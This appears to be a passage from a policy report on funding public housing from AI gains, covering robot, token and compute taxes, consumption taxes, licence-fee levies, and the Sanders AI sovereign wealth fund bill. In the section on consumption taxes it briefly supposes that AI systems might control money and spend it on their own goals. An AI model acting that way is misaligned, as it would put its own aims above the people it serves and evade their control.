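*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) argues for a temporary robot tax because of the limits of income tax. Robots replace people in routine jobs and make other people's work more valuable. The government would like to move money from the second group to the routine workers, but it can observe only incomes, and high tax rates on high incomes discourage work. A robot tax makes robots more expensive, which raises routine wages relative to others before any income tax applies. In the paper's calculations, the best rate is about 5% in the first decade, then falls over the next two decades and reaches zero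 once the routine workers who are too old to change occupation have retired. After that, the tax would only make production more expensive, because younger people can choose their jobs knowing about the robots.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning derive a formula that weighs a robot tax's effect on wages at each level of income against the resulting loss of output. Using estimates of industrial robots' effect on American wages, they find a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also show that the best rate can fall as robots spread, even while inequality is rising.

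Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, however, argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that existing taxes already distort the choice between people and machines. Suppose $10,000 of the packer's $50,000 cost goes to the government in taxes on labour, and the remaining $40,000 is the least the packer would accept for the job. The $42,000 machine saves the company $8,000, but the government loses $10,000 in tax. The country has replaced $40,000 worth of human effort with a $42,000 machine. A tax on the machine would then prevent waste instead of causing it.

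*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at about 25% and capital at about 10% in the 2010s, and that the best rates would have been about 18% and 27%. Its preferred policy is to change those rates. If Congress would not do that, it recommends an automation tax of about 10% on tasks that machines do only slightly more cheaply than people. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) adds that a company with robots still pays tax on its profits, its sales and the wages of its remaining workers, so the government does not lose all the tax revenue that the replaced worker brought in.

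None of these papers offers a way to fund a large housing programme. The highest rate that Costinot and Werning suggest is 3.7%, or $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. Raising $400 billion a year at that rate would require American companies to buy about $11 trillion worth of robots a year, a third of GDP. The case for these taxes is that they narrow the gap between workers' wages.

The studies also concern machines that replace routine workers, many of whom already had modest pay. AI that does office work could hurt better-paid people first, and taxing it to protect their wages could widen inequality. Growiec and colleagues report from separate work that taxing AI may become the best policy once cognitive workers are worse off in the labour market than manual workers.

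### Tokens, compute and electricity

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several taxes on AI use that Americans in politics and business proposed in 2025 and 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on AI providers for each token, and Mallory McMorrow, while running for the Senate in Michigan, included a "Token Tax" in a plan to protect workers. Gabriel Weinberg, the head of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, about the same as the employer's payroll tax on a worker. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a tax of about 3% on revenue from the use of AI models.

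A fixed charge per token would be a poor tax. The commentator Dave Friedman objects that AI companies write the software that splits text into tokens, so they could make each token longer and owe less tax for the same work. He also says that the price of a token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% when a million tokens cost $10. At that rate of decline, the same number of tokens would cost 5 cents a year later, and the tax would be twenty times the price. Weinberg's and Amodei's versions avoid both problems because they are percentages of the money paid.

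Any tax on buying AI services gives customers a reason to stop buying them. A company can avoid a token tax by running a model on its own computers. Faivre and Cen think most companies would find this too expensive if the tax were low, but the largest ones might not. A token tax also does not cover the computing used to train a model.

A tax on renting data centre capacity would cover training as well, although a large company could avoid it by building its own data centre. A tax on the electricity that data centres use would cover both rented and owned machines, and utilities already meter that electricity. Virginia's legislature approved such a tax in 2026. Unless it taxed both, the government would have trouble telling electricity used for AI from electricity used for storing photographs. Companies could also avoid a state tax by building their next data centre in another state. Growiec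 and colleagues discuss another way to tax compute, from Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2040* (2026). Governments would cap the production of robots and AI hardware and sell permits to build them. A company would have to pay before it built anything, which makes the charge harder to evade.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the argument of Diamond and Mirrlees to all of these proposals. They would tax the tokens and robot services that households buy and exempt what businesses buy. Governments could do this through value-added tax, a sales tax that businesses reclaim on their purchases so that only the final customer bears it. An airline that replaced its call centre with AI would pay no tax on the tokens, and the government would collect tax when passengers bought tickets. This is sound economics, but the token tax would be small because it would raise money only from people's own subscriptions. Most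 of the revenue would come from an ordinary tax on everything households buy.

Growiec and colleagues find that, in the short run, taxing AI services and paying out the proceeds equally could reduce inequality even more than taxing capital would, because so few people own AI companies. But they expect software income to dwindle in the long run. If it does, a token tax would collect a smaller and smaller share of output, while a tax on compute and robots would keep its base.

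That forecast depends on the weakest part of the model. It is still a good reason not to rely on a token tax alone to fund homes promised decades ahead, but it is a weak reason to reject the tax for the next ten years.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood think that taxes on consumption should become the main source of revenue if machines come to do almost all the work. People spend money whether it comes from wages, dividends or inherited wealth, so a tax on spending eventually collects from all three.

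A consumption tax also discourages saving less than a tax on capital income does. Suppose the government adds 25% to all prices. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or can save the money at 5% and buy $84 worth next year. The reward for waiting is still 5%. If the government instead took 25% of the interest, the reward would be 3.75%. The consumption tax reduces what the original $100 can buy, so it is partly a tax on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood consider this one of its strengths.

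A consumption tax takes a higher percentage of income from poorer households because they spend a larger share of what they earn. Under a 10% tax on spending, a household that earns $30,000 and spends all of it would pay $3,000, or 10% of its income. A household that earns $300,000 and spends half would pay $15,000, or 5%. If the government split the $18,000 equally between them, the poorer household would get $9,000 and come out $6,000 ahead. Whether a consumption tax helps poor people therefore depends on how the government uses the money. Spending the same total on public homes for people on low incomes would help them more than equal payments to everyone.

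Korinek and Lockwood also consider how taxing consumption could stop working. This could happen if a few people owned the AI industry, already had everything they wanted to buy, and put nearly all their profits into more AI. It could also happen if AI systems controlled the money and spent it on their own goals. In either case, little of the income would be spent on anything the government can tax as consumption. The government would then have to tax the AI capital itself, including the return that investors require.

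They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more now leaves a smaller tree to cut from later. In their simplest version, the best tax rate depends only on how much people prefer having things now rather than later, and is about 4% of the capital a year. If people are less willing to accept uneven consumption over time, and the capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%. Corporate tax offices could collect this tax, but they would have to drop the deductions for depreciation and interest, which exist largely to keep the required return free of tax.

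### Profits that leave as licence fees

Countries with no leading AI company of their own also have difficulty taxing the profits of foreign ones. Suppose a British company takes in £100 million, spends £60 million on staff and other costs, and pays £30 million to an American AI company for the use of its models. Its profit is £10 million, and a 25% profit tax collects £2.5 million. The fee is a deductible cost, so Britain collects nothing on it, although much of it may be profit for the AI company. A 10% levy on AI companies' revenue from British customers would collect £3 million, regardless of how much profit the AI company reported or where.

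Wossnig simulated what each tax would collect in a country in this position, with the United Kingdom as the example. The simulated households, companies, government and foreign owners earn, spend and invest over 600 periods. By the later periods, robots do about 95% of routine tasks and AI does about 99% of office tasks. The robots operate in Britain, while the AI models belong to companies abroad, which charge a licence fee above the cost of running them. Wossnig sets this fee at a quarter of the value that office work produces, or about 13% of the country's output.

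| Policy | Revenue as a share of output | Share of capital in Britain that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees as they leave, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax, AI levy and all AI servers in Britain | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax is hard to avoid because companies can't easily move a robot out of the warehouse where it operates. But in the simulation, robots earn little above their cost because any company can buy one; the large profits are in the licence fees. Corporate tax collects almost nothing. Without a levy on the fees, the foreign owners use them to buy British companies and end up with about 69% of the capital.

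Some of these results depend on Wossnig's assumptions. Competition eliminates ordinary profits in the simulated economy, so corporate tax would fail there even without the licence fees, but real British companies do pay it. The model also requires the foreign owners to spend their fees on British assets. When Wossnig lets them take the fees home as goods instead, their share of the capital falls, reaching zero if they take everything, and output in Britain drops by as much as 30%.

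The revenue is also large only because AI does nearly everything. A 10% levy that raises 3.7% of output requires AI income worth more than a third of the economy. Britain's AI income is far below that share. A 3% levy like Amodei's would raise £30 million for each £1 billion that AI companies earned there. The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the amounts, and it stays the same when Wossnig varies the size of the fee.

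When Wossnig was writing in mid-2026, the leading AI companies were still losing money. A profit tax collects nothing from a company making a loss, but a levy on revenue still raises money. If a company takes in £100 and spends £110, a 3% levy increases its loss from £10 to £13. The levy gives the government money earlier than a profit tax would, but it could also push a weaker competitor out of the market and leave the strongest companies freer to raise prices.

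British customers could pay part of the levy. Suppose an AI company would have 100 million subscribers if its service were free, and loses a million of them for each $1 it adds to the monthly price. If serving a subscriber costs nothing, the company's most profitable price is $50 with or without a 10% levy on revenue, so it bears the whole levy. If serving each subscriber costs $20 a month, its most profitable price rises from $60 to about $61.10 with the levy. It then owes $6.11 per subscriber and recovers $1.11 of that through the higher price. Where several companies compete and none makes more than it needs to stay in business, customers would pay nearly all of the levy. A levy on AI revenue therefore falls mainly on the company only when the company has economic rent to tax.

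### Capital flight, profit shifting and the replies

Companies can respond to a tax with capital flight, such as putting their next data centre in another country, or with profit shifting, which moves only their reported profits. In profit shifting, one part of a company usually charges another a price that makes the profit appear where taxes are low. Growiec and colleagues expect a good deal of both if countries each raise taxes on capital on their own, because capital moves across borders much more easily than workers do.

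Wossnig tested the two responses separately. Moving four-fifths of the AI servers out of Britain does not change the revenue from the levy, because it falls on what the AI company earns from British customers. Wossnig acknowledges that this is close to true by definition, but it does show that a government can choose a tax that server location does not affect. Profit shifting does reduce revenue. When the foreign company can route its fees through a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and is quick to do so, British revenue from the combined taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. The levy therefore needs rules that define a British sale by where the customer is, and tax officials who check the prices that companies charge their own subsidiaries.

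An AI company could also respond by offering less in Britain. When the simulation includes this response, output settles at about 78% of its untaxed level, which is a very large loss for a tax that collects a few percent. Revenue still rises with the tax rate, all the way to 40%. But Wossnig capped how much the levy could reduce output in any one period, so the simulation is weak evidence that high rates would raise more revenue. The size of the output loss is also uncertain because it depends on a guess about how strongly AI companies would react.

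A tax on the provider is easier to avoid in the United States, where the leading AI companies are. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey argues that an American token tax would mainly make foreign models more attractive. A customer could switch to a Chinese provider that didn't pay it. The usual reply is to tax the customer's purchase whatever the provider's nationality. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect consumption taxes on digital services this way, with the seller adding the tax at checkout. A company could still avoid the tax by downloading a free Chinese model and running it itself.

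Unlike Britain, the United States can tax the owners, since many of them live there. Wossnig finds that wealth taxes reduce inequality far more than income taxes do. The simulation assumes that each percentage point of tax moves about 2% of household wealth abroad, in line with research on how many of the richest people leave. Even so, a 2% wealth tax cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15. An effect this large is hard to believe as a forecast. The simulated government takes part of the tax in shares at their accounting value, without lowering share prices, and builds up a majority stake in the economy's companies. A real wealth tax would lead to disputes over what private companies are worth, and owners would have to sell shares to pay it.

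Foreign governments that tax American technology companies also risk retaliation from the United States. Between 2019 and 2021, the United States opened trade investigations into digital services taxes in six countries, including Britain and France, and decided on 25% tariffs before suspending them. In early 2025 the president ordered the investigations renewed, and members of Congress drafted a tax aimed at countries with such measures. Canada has since repealed its digital tax, India has dropped a similar levy and Italy has agreed to change its own. Treaties also usually cap taxes on licence fees at between a few percent and the mid-teens, well below the 30% that Wossnig simulated.

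A government that wants to avoid this dispute could instead try to reduce the licence fees. If British companies could get almost the same results from free models, foreign AI companies could not charge much above their costs, and British customers would gain through lower prices. Wossnig finds that this kind of competition prevents foreigners from buying up the economy about as well as taxing them does, and gives the United States no reason to retaliate. But the government would have no economic rent to tax, so it would have to pay for public housing from another source.

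## Public ownership of shares in AI companies

A government can also collect part of the gain from AI by owning shares in the companies that earn it. A share entitles its owner to part of any future payouts by the company, so its price today reflects profits investors expect years from now.

Suppose an AI company is losing money, but investors value it at $100 billion because they expect it to do well in the 2030s. The 21% federal tax on profits raises nothing from it this year, but a government that owned 5% of the shares would have an asset worth $5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 billion if the company's value tripled and nothing if the company failed. The government would also lose future tax revenue if the company failed, but it is less likely to have promised anyone yearly payments from taxes on profits that did not yet exist.

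Owning shares also avoids the problem of profit shifting, because a shareholder owns part of a company's profits wherever the company reports them. This mostly helps the company's home country. Britain, for example, cannot order an American company to issue shares to the British Treasury, so it would have to buy them or bargain for them.

The benefit to the public depends on how the government gets its stake. If it borrows $100 billion at 4.5% to buy shares that return 7%, it makes $2.5 billion in an average year and takes the whole risk of a crash. If it gets the shares free, their previous owners bear the cost. Under the 50% cash-flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe, the government pays half the cost of each new project and gets half of what the project earns. If a law made companies hand over half their shares, the government would get half the earnings without paying half the cost.

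### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest plan of this kind, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, which covers data centres, chips and other equipment for AI, advanced robots, and models whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The threshold applies to sales, not profits, so a company that is losing money could still owe the tax.

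Companies would pay by issuing enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50% of the total. If a company has 100 million shares worth $200 each, it issues another 100 million to the Treasury. It receives no money for them, so the company is still worth $20 billion, and each share is now worth $100. The existing shareholders lose half the value of their holdings, but the company has as much cash for research and wages as before.

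Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the Treasury the same number free, which would keep the public stake at 50%. A company that handed over too few shares would have to bring the stake up to 60%. A company usually could not avoid these rules by moving its head office abroad, because the bill would still treat it as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of the new company.

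Many large AI companies also sell other things. The bill would give them 90 days to split off their AI business, so that the Treasury would receive half of, say, Google's AI and data centre business but none of its advertising business. The new AI company could not run any other kind of business, own shares in one, lend to one or share directors with one.

The bill's ninety-day deadline leaves very little time to separate staff, buildings, patents and contracts that a company's divisions have shared for years. One clause delays the tax until the separation is complete, but another makes it due by the deadline at the latest, so it is unclear when a company that missed the deadline would owe it. The bill also bars any entity with another line of business from holding an AI company. Taken literally, that would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI, and it might stop pension funds from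 owning AI shares.

### What the fund could pay

The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, under a seven-member commission that would also vote the shares. Each year Congress could appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average value over the previous twelve months, minus running costs, but it would have to pass a further law to spend anything. The permitted uses are direct payments to the public and a decent standard of living for everyone, including health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. The bill does not reserve a portion of the money for any of these uses.

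In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimated that half of the companies was worth $7 trillion at the prices of the time. Five percent of that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million residents. This is close to the $400 billion a year that the government would need from new sources to collect a quarter of the gain by year ten.

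The more the fund spent on homes, the smaller its cheques would be. If a home costs $400,000 to build, spending $100 billion a year would build 250,000 homes and leave $735 a person for cheques. Building 700,000 homes a year, the low end of what the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution asked for in 1964, would cost $280 billion and reduce the cheques to about $205.

The fund would also need a source of cash, because shares worth $7 trillion do not bring in $350 billion a year unless the companies pay it out or the fund sells some of them. Under the bill, no payout may require a sale of shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* describes this as a ban on selling, but the bill's wording is looser. The bill also pays into the fund any "gain" from the shares, which normally means profit on a sale. Sanders told reporters that the money would come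 from dividends, and conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

The newsletter writer Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies typically pay dividends of about 0.5%, not 5%, because they reinvest their profits. At that rate, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. Ordering the companies to pay 5% would be expensive because dividends go to every shareholder. The companies would have to pay $700 billion for the public to receive $350 billion, with the rest going to private owners.

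Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to influence the companies or sell them for cash, but cannot keep doing both. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its holding would fall from 50% of each company to about 30% after ten years. Payouts could still hold steady over that time if share prices rose about 5% a year.

The fund could raise some money without reducing its ownership stake. Established technology companies often return cash to shareholders by buying back their own shares. If a company spent $10 billion on buybacks and a fund that owned 50% of it supplied half of the shares, the fund would get $5 billion and still own 50%. This only works for companies with cash to spare. The leading AI developers have been raising money from investors to pay for computers, and as long as they do, the fund would have little to spend on homes. Congress could instead borrow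 the $350 billion and let the fund keep its shares, but that would add nearly a fifth to a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion.

### Who would pay, and what it would do to investment

Most of the cost would fall on rich people. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all equities. But public employees also have a stake. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's stock market listing. Issuing new shares to the Treasury would halve the value of those plans' holdings.

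Economists have long argued that a tax on existing wealth does not discourage investment if it is unexpected and everyone believes it will never be repeated, because the investment has already happened. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but under the rule on later share issues, a company that has already paid it pays again every time it raises money.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, with the Treasury and the private owners holding $50 billion each, and it needs $10 billion for a data centre. If it sells shares to raise this, it has to give the Treasury the same number free. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the private owners, old and new, hold half of that, $55 billion. They have put in $10 billion, but their stake has grown by only $5 billion. The data centre would have to be worth $20 billion for them to break even.

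If the company instead borrowed the $10 billion or used its own profits, any data centre worth more than $10 billion would benefit both the Treasury and the private owners. So the bill would discourage selling shares, but not investment itself. This would matter little to companies with large profits, but a young company that depends on outside investors would have to borrow, which is dangerous for a business that may fail. Congress could fix this by making the Treasury pay for its matching shares, or by letting the public stake shrink when a company sells new shares for cash.

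Investors in start-ups would also anticipate the tax. In the earlier example, where one AI company in ten succeeds, the Treasury would take half of the successful company and share none of the nine losses, so investors would get back $6 billion of the $10 billion they invested. A company with $199 million in AI sales would have a strong reason to stop growing.

Supporters can reply that AI profits may be so large that investors would still put money in for half of them. Sanders also partly wants less investment. His office quotes him as saying that Americans must have the ability to slow AI down. That position is coherent, but it undermines the $7 trillion estimate, because investors set share prices expecting that the companies would grow fast and that private owners would keep all the profits. If prices fell by 40%, the annual payout would fall from $350 billion to $210 billion, or about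 $620 a person.

### Valuation and concentrated risk

A tax paid in shares avoids one of the main problems of a wealth tax, because a company can hand over half its shares without anyone having to agree on what they are worth. The bill also requires companies to hand over the same proportion of each class of shares, so they could not keep the valuable ones and give the Treasury the rest.

The payout depends on a valuation. If shares have no market price, the Treasury would value them at least once a year using the latest sale, an appraisal or another reasonable method. The latest sale may be a small purchase by one enthusiastic investor, and Congress would be under pressure to accept a generous figure because a higher value allows more spending.

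Market prices are easier to check, but they move a lot. If AI shares fell by 15% in a week, a $7 trillion fund would lose more than $1 trillion. Averaging twelve month-end values would smooth out a bad week but not a three-year slump, and a housing programme needs steady money for longer than three years.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses if the shares fall. The government would not lose any purchase money, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But a city that had started building 10,000 homes counting on the promised payout would still have to find the money elsewhere. Revenue from taxes on AI profits and shareholders' gains would probably fall at the same time.

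A fund made up of AI shares could work as a kind of insurance. If AI takes over much paid work and its owners become very rich, the fund grows just when people need it. If AI disappoints, the fund shrinks, but more people still have their jobs. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. The gains would then go to customers or to companies that use AI, such as banks and airlines, whose shares the Sanders fund would not own. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would cover more of the possible outcomes.

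### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund could invest in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The plan leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the initial money would come from. It describes its ideas as "early and exploratory".

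According to Gardels, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed some years earlier that funding come from companies above a certain size, which would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If a company paid in new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22% after ten years and half after 28. This would reach the Sanders stake slowly, and investors could plan for it, but it is a heavy yearly tax that would cut a 10% annual return to about 7.25%.

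In July 2026 the Financial Times reported a much smaller offer, in which OpenAI would donate 5% of its shares to a federal fund and other companies could do the same (The Next Web, 2026). The report named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but none had commented publicly. Cameron cites a later report in the Washington Sun that Altman had privately rejected the plan.

The table shows what each stake would pay at 5% a year if the AI companies were together worth $14 trillion and OpenAI were worth $850 billion. The Sanders estimate implies the first value, and the second is from Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

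| Public stake | Value of the fund | Payout at 5% | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all the AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| 2.5% a year in shares, after ten years | $3.1 trillion | $157 billion | $460 |
| 5% of all the AI companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

At $400,000 a home, a 5% donation from OpenAI alone would therefore pay for only about 5,300 homes a year nationwide. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned part of a company, and had promised the public income from it, would find it harder to let that company fail. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund to rescue an AI company, although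 a later Congress could use other money.

The findings at the start of the U.S. Senate bill list Anthropic as another company that "has proposed" a sovereign wealth fund, which is an overstatement. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) included such funds among nine groups of ideas, as an option if AI causes dramatic job losses, and cautioned that the ideas did not necessarily represent the company's positions.

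Anthropic (2026) has since published a policy framework with different measures for different levels of unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, it recommends investment accounts for everybody, which could be funded partly with AI companies' shares. Anthropic is less certain about the right answers for unprecedented unemployment, but mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing as possibilities.

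Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies more on taxes in his essay from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He suggests that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He mentions universal capital accounts as another method but does not call for public shareholding in AI companies.

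### The Trump administration and Britain

President Trump ordered work on an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had made little progress on it and was investing directly in individual companies instead. In August 2025, for example, the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants the company had been due to receive.

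In June 2026 Trump described an arrangement for AI in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Stan reported that no legal mechanism for it existed. In an October interview that Cameron quotes, TIME asked Trump about a public stake in AI companies, and he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." As of early December no fund exists. The Sanders bill is not law, and Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

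In *A Piece of the Machine* (30 August 2026), the Labour MP Byrne suggested a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gain when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company make money. Byrne's main reason is trust. In a King's College London poll, 65% of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. Byrne fears that Britain will adopt AI slowly if people think they have nothing to gain.

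Unlike the Sanders tax, this proposal offers companies something in exchange for their shares. Power for data centres is scarce in Britain, and Byrne reports that the network has offered Microsoft connection dates as late as 2033. If an earlier connection were worth £100 million to a company, the government could ask for £60 million of shares in return and the company would still be better off accepting. The public would collect economic rent from a scarce place in the queue, and no investor would lose anything they already had.

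The shares a government can get are limited to the value of the public help it gives in return, and officials may be bad at judging that value. Giving companies early grid connections in exchange for shares could raise money for housing but leave fewer places to build it, because homes need electricity too. In 2022 London's planners warned that data centres had used up so much capacity in parts of west London that some new housing might have to wait years for a connection.

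*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies receiving major public research grants, computing time or contracts give a public fund between 1% and 5% of their equity in return. This works best when the government negotiates the shares before it provides the support, because it has little to bargain with afterwards.

### Accounts that people own

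Universal basic capital (UBC) would spread ownership of productive assets to everyone. Syed and colleagues cite the social policy scholar Julian Le Grand as an advocate. A state fund can provide this if everyone has an equal right to its dividend, but many UBC proposals would put shares in each person's own account.

If the government divided the $7 trillion Sanders fund equally, each resident would get an account worth about $20,600. A person who left it alone for ten years at a 5% return would have about $33,500. Someone who sold everything in the first month to pay off debts or put down a deposit on a flat would have no investment income afterwards. People in financial trouble would be the most likely to sell, so ownership could become concentrated again unless the law restricted withdrawals. But the restrictions would make the account less useful in an emergency.

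The United States has started on a small scale, with the federal government putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. Anthropic wants to make the accounts permanent, extend them first to young people starting work and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and allow withdrawals for retraining and moving house. It concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for jobs that people lose soon.

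A private account protects its owner's money from a government that would rather spend it on something else, but this protection also makes the money hard to use for building homes. A housing agency cannot borrow against millions of private accounts, and account holders who bid for the same flats do not increase the supply. A public fund can pay for construction, but each person's claim on it depends on the law that created it.

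### Meade's social dividend and Sweden's funds

The British economist James Meade set out much of this argument in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, published in 1964, the same year as the Triple Revolution memorandum. Meade argued that if automation greatly reduced the share of income that goes to work, the few people who owned most of the property would become extremely rich, and many others would end up working as their servants. He thought higher wages could not solve this without causing unemployment, so he looked for ways to spread ownership.

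One of them was for the state to own a large part of the country's business capital, about half in some of Meade's later writing, and to pay the income to every citizen as a "social dividend". Private managers would continue to run the companies. Meade called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because it reversed what Britain did with coal and the railways after the Second World War. The government took over the management of those industries and compensated the owners with government bonds, and the interest on the bonds used up much of the profit.

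The state therefore had to acquire the shares without taking on an equal debt. Meade's methods, such as running budget surpluses and taxing large fortunes and inheritances, were slow. The Sanders bill would bring public ownership to a similar level about three months after becoming law, but would also give the commission the votes that Meade wanted the state to leave alone.

Sweden came closest to trying compulsory share issues. In the 1970s its main trade union federation, LO, negotiated similar pay for similar work across the country. This held down wages at the most successful companies and left their shareholders with unusually high profits. In 1975 the LO economist Rudolf Meidner and two colleagues proposed that larger companies each year issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to union-controlled funds.

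Under Meidner's plan, a company would keep its cash for investment and issue shares to the funds. If it earned 10% a year on its value, the funds would gain about 2% of the company each year and hold a majority after about 35 years. The plan was a profits tax payable in shares, so a company that made a loss would issue none. This makes the plan gentler on young companies than the Sanders bill. Workers would not receive individual dividends. The funds would use their income for things like education and buying more shares.

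Business owners fought the plan for years, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. The Social Democrats lost the 1976 election after more than forty years in office, partly because of the funds, although nuclear power was another major issue. When they returned to government, they passed a much weaker law. Companies paid a tax on high profits and a small extra payroll charge, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold as much as a tenth of the votes in a listed company. The funds stopped receiving new money in 1990, and the centre-right government elected in 1991 closed them and gave much of their assets to research foundations.

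Sweden never introduced compulsory share issues, so its experience provides no evidence on whether they reduce investment. It does provide evidence on politics. The compromise funds owned only a few percent of the stock market and paid no dividend to ordinary households, so few people lost anything they could see when a new government abolished them. Alaska, by contrast, has paid its residents a yearly cheque since 1982, and politicians there have found the payments very hard to stop.

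### Whether Congress could take the shares

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states according to their population, which would make no sense for a tax on a few companies that are mostly in California. In 1895 the Supreme Court applied this rule to taxes on the income from property. In 2024 it upheld a tax on the undistributed foreign profits of American-owned companies but left open whether Congress can tax what people own without dividing the tax this way.

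Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity", and the Supreme Court has upheld excises on doing business as a corporation since 1911. Opponents would argue that a tax of half a company's shares is a tax on property, not an excise.

They could also argue that the government was taking private property without compensation. Courts rarely accept this argument against an ordinary tax paid in money, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for raisin growers whom the government had ordered to hand over part of their crop. If companies had to issue new shares, the government could answer that nobody was surrendering a share they already owned, although the effect on existing shareholders' wealth would be the same. The outcome is hard to predict, and a lawsuit could delay the money for years.

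Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a broader objection. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that DeHaven contrasts the bill with the funds of Norway and Alaska, which hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. DeHaven adds that a president cannot create a federal fund by executive order, so Trump would also need Congress.

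Sanders answers that AI is a public resource because companies trained it on books, art, journalism and computer code that hundreds of millions of people produced. This is a fair argument for sharing the profits of AI models, but it doesn't support the bill well, because the bill would also tax chipmakers and data centre owners, and many of the writers and programmers live outside the United States and would get nothing. The argument from economic rent is stronger, because the government can tax rent without claiming to have owned anything first.

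## Why housing may stay expensive when production gets cheap

Whether the money comes from taxes or shares, the number of homes it pays for depends on their price, which covers both the building and its location. Machines could make buildings much cheaper, but they cannot make more plots within walking distance of a city centre.

Suppose a house costs $400,000 to build anywhere. It sells for $450,000 on a $50,000 plot in a small town and for $1.2 million on an $800,000 plot in an expensive city. If robots halve the cost of building and land prices don't change, the small-town house becomes 44% cheaper and the city house 17% cheaper.

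In the city, though, the price of the plot would probably rise. Buyers were paying $1.2 million for a limited number of homes, and cheaper building doesn't add any if the city allows no more. A builder who can put up a house for $200,000 and sell it for $1.2 million can afford to pay $1 million for the plot. Rival builders will bid the price up to about that level, so the landowner gets the whole saving. In the small town, farmers at the edge will sell more plots for about $50,000 each, so builders have to undercut each other and the saving goes to the buyers.

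In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) imagined robots building a house for little more than the cost of renting the robots. The example assumes the house stands "on land you already own", which most people looking for a home do not have.

### Land's part in house prices since 1870

*No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) compiles yearly house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, prices stayed about the same from the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, then rose strongly, by amounts that varied widely between countries. Rising land prices account for about 80% of the increase since the Second World War, and building costs account for most of the rest.

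Statisticians usually calculate the price of the land under a house by subtracting the cost of building the house from its sale price. The land price therefore includes anything else that makes homes expensive, such as the value of a hard-to-get building permit. So the 80% does not show that rich countries are running out of physical land.

The economists David Miles and James Sefton argued in 2021 that transport explains much of the pattern. Railways, trams and cars kept opening up new land for commuters until about the middle of the twentieth century. After that, journeys stopped getting much faster, and rising incomes pushed up the price of land already within reach. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that the long-run rise in capital's share of net income in rich countries since the late 1940s came from housing. So owners of homes and land were already gaining for decades while factories became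 more productive.
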